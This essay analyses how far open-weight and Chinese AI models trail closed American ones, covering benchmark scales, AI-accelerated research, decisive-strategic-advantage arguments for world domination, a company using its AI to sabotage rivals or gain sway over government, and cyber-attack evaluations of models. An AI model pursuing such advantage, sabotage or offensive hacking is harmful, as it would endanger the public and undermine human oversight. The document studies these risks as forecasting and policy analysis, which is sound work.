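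Real capability can't become infinite, so a hyperbola could describe only a limited period before chips, data or something else slowed the leader. The evidence for hyperbolic growth is also weak. METR found that an exponential curve fitted time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic or a linear one. Epoch AI later found growth faster than a single exponential, but a slower exponential followed by a faster one described it about as well as anything else. On such a path, the gap ratio rises once, over the length of one lag, and then stays constant.

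### Whether the gap grows depends on the scale

An exponential curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A constant difference on that scale is a constant ratio on an ordinary one, so the ordinary difference grows as both models improve. Two analysts can therefore disagree about whether the gap between the same two frontiers is growing, without either making a mistake, if one uses a logarithmic scale and the other an ordinary one.

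This happened with open-weight models. Epoch AI lists METR's results for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. Each had the longest time horizon of the open-weight models tested by that date.

| | June 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | 2.2 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Best closed model | 8.6 minutes | 137 minutes |
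| Difference | 6 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Ratio | 3.8× | 2.5× |
| Calendar lag | 15 months | 8 months |

Open-weight models fell much further behind when the gap is measured in minutes, but gained ground when it is measured in doublings or months. The error margins are wide enough that the change in the ratio could be chance.

The ECI behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon, so a frontier that gains 14 points a year should double its horizon every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's figure. At that rate of conversion, a constant 8-point gap means that the leader's horizon is always about three times the follower's. As the follower's horizon grows from one hour to ten, the leader's grows from three hours to thirty.

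Doublings of the time horizon differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Since the frontier reached 30 minutes in late 2024, horizons have doubled faster than before even though each doubling is harder, which strengthens the case that progress sped up.

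The essay *General capability* argues that no measure of AI capability has a meaningful vertical axis. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. This is a fair objection to the idea of one true gap, but people who use these estimates usually care about a particular consequence and can choose a scale that tracks it.

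Some consequences depend on whether a model crosses a threshold, such as being able to break into a certain kind of network. The calendar lag is the natural measure for these, but faster progress still matters because the leader crosses more thresholds before the follower reaches the first. If closed models gain two dangerous abilities a year and open-weight models follow six months later, network defenders have an average of one ability to prepare for at a time. If closed models gain four a year, defenders have an average of two to prepare for at a time, still with six months for each.

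Benchmark scales may exaggerate the gap in AI's value for ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

A constant overstatement would not affect the ratio between two models. If every horizon were really 33 times shorter, the leader's would still be three times the follower's. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, which gives this view some support. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continues, a six-month lag means a smaller capability gap in real work than on a benchmark,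 but four months of data from one company is limited evidence.

A benchmark gap can also make no practical difference for a while. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard the organization expects of an employee. An employer who needs that standard gets little from the leader's extra points until some model meets it. After that, the lag is how long the employer must wait for a second supplier.

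## Whether the lag stays fixed when AI speeds up AI research

Some forecasters argue that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI systems do most of the work of AI research. Their calculation holds if rivals stay the same number of months behind while the leader accelerates. But the lag could also shrink or grow, depending on who can use these systems for research and when.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

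The argument goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala, 2016, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*). In Bostrom's account, whether the leading project gets this advantage depends on the lag between it and the next project, and on the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts, so even a small lead is enough. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible, and the size of the lead matters a great deal.

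In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argued that even a fairly slow takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restates the argument. He reasons that during the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead was probably enough to overpower everyone else. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads that long are common in technology, so a company might well have one when takeoff begins and keep it for a few years.

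Epoch AI estimates that the US leads China by seven months, which is within Kokotajlo's range. By his rule, that lead would be enough only if AI sped up progress about 50-fold.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates most of its research and reaches a *progress multiplier* of 10. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the multiplier as the number of weeks of software progress without AI help that equal one week with it, where software means the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capability. At a multiplier of 10, a three-month lead equals 30 months of progress without AI help.

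The forecast assumes that a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers at a fraction of the cost, arrives in March 2027. It then estimates when three further milestones will follow.

| Milestone | Median date | Progress multiplier | Three-month lead, in years of human-only progress | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 1.25 | 4 years |
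| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 6.25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 62.5 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | 500 | – |

A lead of 62 years is less secure than it sounds because the steps between milestones also get longer, as the last column shows. A three-month lead covers about a third of the step to the next milestone in the first two rows and two-thirds in the third.

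The multiplier also applies only to software. Suppose training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and software normally improves fourfold a year. A software multiplier of 10 then makes overall progress about five times as fast, so a three-month lead equals 15 or 16 months of progress at the normal rate, instead of the 30 it would equal if compute growth sped up tenfold too.

In this forecast, takeoff lasts about 13 months, which is Bostrom's in-between case. A follower three months behind would have its own superhuman coder in June 2027, before the leader had a superhuman AI researcher. A follower seven months behind would have its superhuman coder in October, when the leader was a month away from a superintelligent AI researcher. Both followers would be in takeoff well before the leader finished. The dates are very uncertain, with an 80 percent interval for artificial superintelligence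 that runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

In other models, too, the length of takeoff depends on how much AI speeds up research. Tom Davidson's model, as a reviewer describes it in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, simulates the whole economy. In it, AI automates part of the research on software and chips, which improves AI further. The model's most important parameter is the "FLOP gap", the factor by which training compute grows during takeoff. If that factor were 1,000 and effective compute grew 25-fold a year, takeoff would last 26 months. If AI doubled the pace, takeoff would last 13 months, and a seven-month lag would be more than half of that.

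Forecasters have changed their minds about the speedup more than once. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier AI 2027 model had, largely because it projected less help from AI before that point. Eleven months later, Mowshowitz interpreted METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that progress was several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline.

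### When followers speed up too

In his review, Kokotajlo also withdraws part of his argument. He had treated a lead measured in ideas as a lead in time. If every project starts innovating ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

He compares the projects to two identical cars joining a highway, with the first entering the ramp three seconds ahead. As both accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project makes all its own progress and keeps it secret. If 90 percent of the first car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

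Suppose the follower is six months and 6 points behind, and both developers gain 1 point a month. Public discoveries then start giving each of them 9 points a month. The leader adds 1 point a month of its own, and the follower, which has fewer ideas to build on, adds 0.9. After a year the gap has grown slightly, to 7.2 points, but the lag has fallen to about three weeks because the leader now gains 10 points a month.

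The lag therefore depends on when the follower gets the speedup. The next table shows the position a year after the leader's pace doubles, again starting from a lag of six months and a gap of 6 points.

| When the follower speeds up | Gap | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same day as the leader | 6 points | 3 months | 3 months |
| On reaching the level at which the leader sped up | 12 points | 6 months | 6 months |
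| Never | 18 points | 9 months | 18 months |

The first row roughly describes a leader that sells its best model immediately, because its rivals' researchers can use that model too. The second row fits better if the leader keeps the model for its own staff, because the follower has to build an equally good AI researcher before it gets the same help. If the follower can build one but can't afford to run it, the third row fits better.

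Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage was less likely the more widely progress was spread. He still thought such an advantage probable if a single company did 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. That condition is hard to check because nobody knows which research will turn out to be important.

### What helps a follower keep up

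Epoch AI points out, in an essay on developers with a tenth of the leader's compute, that a shortcut closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. At first, imitation seems to do this. A small team of academics with limited public information nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several rivals built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Knowing that the approach worked saved them much of the search.

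Publication spreads the details. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) credits China's practice of releasing code and weights with helping its developers innovate close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute. According to *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, companies that keep their methods secret learn one another's by recruiting staff, so knowledge spreads slowly and at high cost.

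But ideas and people move in both directions. Leading companies read their poorer rivals' papers and hire their researchers, often at salaries the rivals can't match. Epoch AI doubts that copying helps followers nearly enough to make up for having a tenth as much compute. Some Chinese developers still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying could replace those experiments.

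Distillation favors the follower more clearly, since a leader has no stronger model to learn from. If the leader sped up, followers would also have a better model to distill. When DeepSeek used the outputs of its R1 model to train smaller Qwen models from Alibaba, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 62 percent on GPQA, against 72 for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 34. About 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) can be enough to distill R1, and Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

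Distillation doesn't replace large-scale training by trial and error, for which a follower needs its own practice tasks and chips. It also stops working if the leader withholds the teacher model. The DeepSeek researchers who expected a lag of up to nine months without distillation were presumably thinking of this. But a leader that sells nothing gives up revenue that could have paid for more chips, and Kokotajlo lists this among the things that might shorten a lead.

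A follower that learns the whole recipe on release day still has to train its own model, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. At a software multiplier of 10, the leader makes 30 months' worth of software progress in that time. AI researchers could help the follower work out the recipe faster, but they can't do much to shorten a training run that already uses every available chip.

Parrack (2026) warns in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a state could take much or all of the lead overnight by stealing an American model's weights or the secrets of its design. Historical comparisons may be too reassuring, because a state that stole a model would need only enough chips to run it. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still tested its first bomb four years after the United States, because it had to build an industry to make the fissile material.

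### AI researchers that only the leader has

The best evidence for a growing lag comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the pace of improvement has increased 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

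Cotra estimates how much help the researchers must be getting to double the overall pace of progress. Capability depends on training compute as well as on methods, so doubling the pace through better methods alone requires methods to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Cotra's final estimate is that Anthropic's researchers work as if they were about ten times as fast, close to the 12-fold speedup that staff informally report.

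That estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was of the same quality, he concluded only that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Even at the low end, a follower without a comparable model would lack a lot of labor.

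It would also need chips to run that labor. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which could make its research 1.9 times as fast even if their AI models were equally good. At that relative speed, the follower's lag would grow by almost six months every year.

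Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's 80 percent. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, he argues, and once that is counted, AI accounts for less than half of the speedup. One formula he uses makes software progress proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If a follower had the same AI researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute for experiments, it would progress at about 35 percent of the leader's pace. So if Tadepalli is right, getting a good model would help a follower less than METR's estimate suggests, because a shortage of chips would still hold it back.

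Secrecy may also affect the lag. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. The company evidently thinks it knows something its rivals don't, but this is weak evidence about how long they would take to discover it.

This evidence does not prove that Anthropic's lead is growing. With other developers' models included, METR's estimate falls to 1.4-fold. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the doubling, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

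### Experiments and hardware

Some research can't go much faster, however many AI researchers a company has. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder speeds up the writing of code about 100-fold, but expect overall progress to become only five times as fast. Researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish, interpret the results and decide what to try next. If coding took 80 percent of the time in a project and nothing else became faster, even instant coding would make the project only five times as fast.

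Kokotajlo and Lifland leave growth in training compute out of their forecast and focus on software, because better algorithms can be used in the next training run almost immediately, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

These limits apply to the leader too, so they are the best reason to doubt that a three-month lead will ever amount to decades of progress. But they don't necessarily shorten the lag. When experiments limit the pace of research, the developer that can run more of them at once has the advantage, and a follower short of chips may fall further behind even if the leader speeds up only modestly.

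Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. That makes a hard limit in the near future less likely, but much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Judgment about which experiment to run could still become a bottleneck.

A fixed lag is probably the best starting assumption for a follower with its own strong models and enough chips to run them. For Chinese developers, the lag seems more likely to grow than shrink if American companies keep their best models internal, since that would cut off distillation just as compute became more useful. If the companies continue to sell those models soon after finishing them, or fail to protect the weights, a shorter lag is quite possible.

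### Using an advantage takes time

A large capability gap gives the leader power only if it can act before the gap closes. Suppose a country needs a year to turn a new model's designs into a working missile defense, and its rival is three months behind. The rival can start building its own defense from the same designs nine months before the leader's is ready. This is true whether the three-month lead equals 30 months of progress at the old pace or 30 years.

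Military plans are hard to speed up for another reason. Luisa Rodriguez reports that two podcast guests, Sam and Nikita, think AI may improve a country's ability to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons but can hardly make success nearly certain, because nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target. Even a 95 percent effective strike would be an enormous gamble. They think the most plausible route is a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons.

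Cyberattacks are also the strongest counterexample to the missile defense example. They need no factory, so a leader might be able to use a short lead to sabotage the follower's research and extend the lead. Kokotajlo also worries that a company could quickly gain influence over its own government by using its AI for lobbying and activism. The number of months a leader needs depends on the plan, and the slow steps in most plans involve people or physical objects.

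### Spending a lead on caution

A developer can also use its lead to slow down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed legislation with a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models.

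Two to three months is shorter than any of the average lags measured for the main groups of followers. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months in early 2026 if ties count as matches, or six if they don't, and Epoch AI estimates China's lag at seven months. Epoch AI found in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on its cyber index. If nothing else changed, a 90-day wait would leave American developers at least a month ahead of open-weight models, counting ties as matches, and about four months ahead of China.

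However, the wait would apply to each major new model, so the delays could add up. Each wait would slow progress less than a full stop would, because research would continue with older models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, models the net effect, generously assuming that the rule applies to every improvement from January 2027. The median delay is about two months for a superhuman AI researcher and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Five months is more than two-thirds of the estimated lead over China.

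Anthropic has started with smaller steps. According to Parekh, it has adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues meanwhile. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

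A law covering all American developers would also disadvantage each of them less than a voluntary wait, because their closest rivals would have to wait too. But it would not bind developers in China. If an American company sold a new model during the waiting period, a Chinese developer with access could use it for research before the company that built it was allowed to. The rule would protect the lead better if developers also held back sales for those months, though they would lose revenue.

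Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, far more than any lead the United States has. He thinks it would therefore probably require an agreement with China. Parrack is more optimistic because he thinks a country with more compute can rebuild its lead. At his ratio of 1.9, a leader that gave up three months of its lead could regain them in a little over six months. This is possible only if export controls hold and nobody steals the models, and Parrack says the lead can't be relied on without better security.

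Estimates of the lead are also uncertain. In May 2026, Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot AI released a model that rivaled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks may not have measured cyber capabilities, and Epoch AI's later estimate is consistent with the low end of Amodei's range. But a government that had planned a six-month pause in May would have had little margin for error.

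The usual statistic would also not show the effect of a pause at first. In the example with round numbers, the leader is at 124 points, and the follower is at 112 and gains 2 points a month. If the leader stops for three months and then resumes its old pace, the backward-looking lag stays at six months for half a year, until the follower reaches 124, and then suddenly drops to three. The forward-looking lag falls from the first day of the pause, but analysts can only forecast it.

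### What the measured lags can show

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, which allows a partial test. If leaders and followers had sped up at the same time, the lag should have fallen by almost half. If followers had sped up only on reaching the level at which the leaders did, the lag should have stayed the same. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models barely changed between its October 2025 and May 2026 analyses. This fits a fixed lag better, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a large change in either direction.

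That acceleration also had a different cause. It coincided with reasoning models, which followers could study and copy within months. A speedup from running a secret model on scarce chips would be harder to copy, and no earlier episode shows how it would affect the lag.

More data would help only after a delay. In the table of three cases, the second and third are identical for the first six months, because the follower has not yet reached the level at which the leader sped up. During that time, no one could tell from the two developers' scores alone whether the lag would hold or grow. If Anthropic's acceleration began in October 2025, Chinese developers seven months behind would have been expected to speed up from about May 2026. There is only about half a year of results since then, and a single release, Kimi K2.6, cut the open-weight lag by more than three months in one day.

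Information from inside the companies could settle the question sooner, especially how much compute each developer gives its AI researchers and how far its internal models are ahead of the ones it sells. METR spent 11 weeks collecting this kind of evidence at Anthropic. There seems to be no comparable public assessment of a Chinese developer, so evidence about the follower still comes from its released models.

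## Estimates for open versus closed and Chinese versus US models

Estimates from 2026 put open-weight models two to ten months behind closed ones, and Chinese models one to eight months behind American ones. Estimates for a single model can also differ by months. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found GLM-5.2 to be 3.4 months behind.

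Other estimates covered more tests, a single field or a later date. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks in June. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covered only hacking and related skills. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days between a closed model first reaching the best open-weight model's score and December 3.

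| Source | Date or period | Comparison | Test | What counts as a match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to October 2025 | Open vs. closed | ECI | A tie or better | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | China vs. US | ECI | Probably overtaking an American record | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open vs. closed | ECI | A tie or better | 4 months on average |
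| LessWrong study | Spring 2026 | Open vs. closed | 9 public benchmarks | Crossing the same score level | 4 to 6 months |
| LessWrong study | Spring 2026 | Open vs. closed | 8 private benchmarks | Crossing the same score level | 8 to 10 months |
| Dborin | June 2026 | Open vs. closed | 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks | Reaching the same score | Just under 5 months on average |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Open vs. closed | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | First closed model with an equal or higher score | 3.4 months |
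| CAISI | July 2026 | China vs. US | Fitted scale, all domains | Similar score | 6 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | China vs. US | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | American models just above and below | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | China vs. US | ECI, preliminary score | American models just above and below | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Open vs. closed | Four agent benchmarks | Beating a landmark model | 4.8 to 6 months |
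| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | Open vs. closed | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | First closed model with an equal or higher score | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | American open vs. closed | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | First closed model with an equal or higher score | 177 days |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open vs. closed | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | Similar performance | 4 to 7 months |
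| CAISI | July 2026 | China vs. US | Fitted scale, cyber only | Similar score | 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Open vs. closed | Cyber version of the ECI | Closed models just above and below | 6 to 7 months |

### Open-weight models and Chinese models

In Epoch AI's estimates that end in 2025, China's average lag is about twice that of open-weight models, even though both estimates use the same index and almost the same years. One reason is that some of the best open-weight models used to be American. By Epoch AI's count, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet within about a month, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took six months to beat it.

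Epoch AI probably also counted matches differently. It gives four months as China's shortest lag. DeepSeek R1 came out only about one month after the first American model that outperformed it, but 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-mini, which it overtook. The four-month minimum therefore suggests that Epoch AI measured each lag from the American model that the Chinese model overtook.

By the end of 2025, comparing open with closed models was almost the same as comparing Chinese with US models. Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max and the company's best open-weight model both scored 145.3 on the ECI. The LessWrong study of 17 benchmarks repeated its analysis with only Chinese open-weight models, and the results hardly changed for the period since Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Before then, the Chinese models were notably further behind than open-weight models as a whole.

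The open-closed and Chinese-US comparisons matter separately again because Amazon, a US company, released a strong open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. Ergo scores 323 on the Progress Index, against 337 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for the closed Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka therefore gives two lags, 93 days for Kimi and 177 for Ergo. A company that wants to run its own model but can't use a Chinese one has to use a model that is almost three months further behind.

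If Moonshot AI had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, Chinese models would still have been about three months behind on December 3, but open-weight models could have lagged by as much as Ergo's 177 days.

### The same model on different tests

Several groups tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so their results show how much the lag depends on the test. The table gives each model's lag at release, in months.

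| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, all domains | 8 | 6 |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | 5 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated networks | More than 7 | Just under 7 |

V4 Pro's lag varies almost fourfold depending on the test. Between April and June, the lag of open-weight models grew on the Artificial Analysis index but shrank on CAISI's scale.

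The fall in CAISI's estimated lag from eight months to six is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. Of the tests that both models took, GLM-5.2 did clearly better only on the hacking challenges of CTF-Archive-Diamond, where it scored 39 percent and V4 Pro about 32. On PortBench, which tests rewriting software tools, it scored 42 percent and V4 Pro 44, well within the margin of error. CAISI's July results also leave out ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle test on which V4 Pro had done badly in May, so some of the two-month drop may come from the change of tests.

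The lags on the Artificial Analysis index are probably short in large part because the index gives coding a large weight. scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58 percent of it in July. Dborin found that the lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other benchmarks had grown moderately. The index will therefore show open-weight models closer to the frontier than an average over many fields would.

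Kimi K3 looked even better on the tests that Moonshot AI chose. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company published and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested cyber capability or long documents. On FrontierMath, which the company did not include, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

The estimated lag also depends on the method of comparison. scaling01's ranges for Kimi K3 run between the release dates of the American models that scored just above and just below it. When scaling01 instead fitted smooth curves to each country's records, the lag rose from about 1.5 months to 2.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, and from 5.3 to 6.1 on the ECI. A curve gives a single new model less influence, which reduces the effect of a lucky score but is misleading if the developer has really broken the trend.

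The lag also depends on the measurement date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3.

### Public and private benchmarks

The LessWrong study found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't download. These figures come from about 110 measurements of the time between a closed model passing a score level and an open-weight model reaching it.

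One explanation is that developers of open-weight models train toward the public tests. Cloutier and colleagues think any developer can easily do this by building practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. If so, the longer lag on private tests is more accurate.

The study speculates that the lag in real work is longer still, partly because closed developers have more business customers to learn from. A little evidence supports this. Stewart reports that when Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with that work. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their benchmarks. They attribute this preference partly to Anthropic's better software around the model.

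In CAISI's evaluation of software engineering ability, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On PortBench, which is private, they scored 42 and 78 percent. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and five times on the private one. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

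Secrecy may not be the main reason, though. PortBench is also harder than SWE-bench Verified, and hard tests can show large gaps even when they are public. On the public CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent, a 3.7-fold difference in odds.

The LessWrong study has the same difficulty. Its private benchmarks include research-level mathematics, abstract puzzles and METR's long software tasks. Its public ones include GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MMLU, an old multiple-choice exam. Open-weight models trailed most in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so either secrecy or the subject could explain the larger gap. On another unusual task, reasoning about 60 photos of IKEA furniture assembly, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind.

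The study also lists several biases, most of which would make the private gap look too large. WeirdML, FrontierMath and METR's time horizons all rely on outside companies to host open-weight models, and faulty hosting may have lowered those models' scores. Closed developers may have seen some of the private questions. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, for example, and the ARC-AGI puzzles may have leaked. Closed models also have more chances at a lucky high score, because most benchmarks include more of them.

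When a benchmark had no result for an important model, Claude Opus 4.7 decided whether that model would have changed the gap enough to justify discarding the data point. The researchers overruled some of its decisions, always to include more data. Many of the public scores for MMLU, GSM8K and Terminal-Bench are also hard to compare, because they came from developers or other contributors who had used different settings.

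CAISI avoided the hosting problem with GLM-5.2, as it had with V4 Pro, by running the model on its own cloud servers, and it still found a lag of six months. But small details of the setup can affect scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by less than 2 points on each of those tests, so a tester who didn't know about the prompt would have reported a much larger gap.

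Bad hosting can therefore widen a gap but probably can't explain all of it. The known biases mostly lengthen the lag measured on private tests, while training toward tests shortens the lag measured on public ones, so the real lag in spring 2026 was probably between the two, at six to eight months. CAISI's estimates for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which combine public and private tests, are consistent with this.

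### Cyber capability

In one of its two tests of cyber capability, AISI gave models 70 separate tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as breaking a code or working out how a program functions without its source code. The easiest 18 were suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 for experts with more than ten years of security experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier.

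AISI also placed models in simulated computer networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack unaided. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model can also get stuck either because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

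AISI's range of 4 to 7 months combines results from two kinds of test and is not a margin of error. Its earlier internal tests, on open-weight models released from January to September 2025, found a lag of 6 to 10 months. CAISI's cyber result for GLM-5.2 supports the shorter end of the new range, because CAISI found the model similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

But GLM-5.2 had only matched models from before April 2026, when cyber capability jumped with the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

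*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in The Last Ones, a network attack test, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so completing the attack shows only that a model can break into a small, poorly protected system.

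The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 real flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target. The best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into months, but CAISI's other figures give a lower limit for K3's lag. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, 100 days before Moonshot AI released K3. K3 was therefore at least 3.3 months behind on this test, and more if an earlier closed model had passed K3's 32 percent. The comparison is rough, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in CAISI's own assessment and 24 percent in the joint one, but the difference between Mythos Preview and K3 is much larger than those 3 points.

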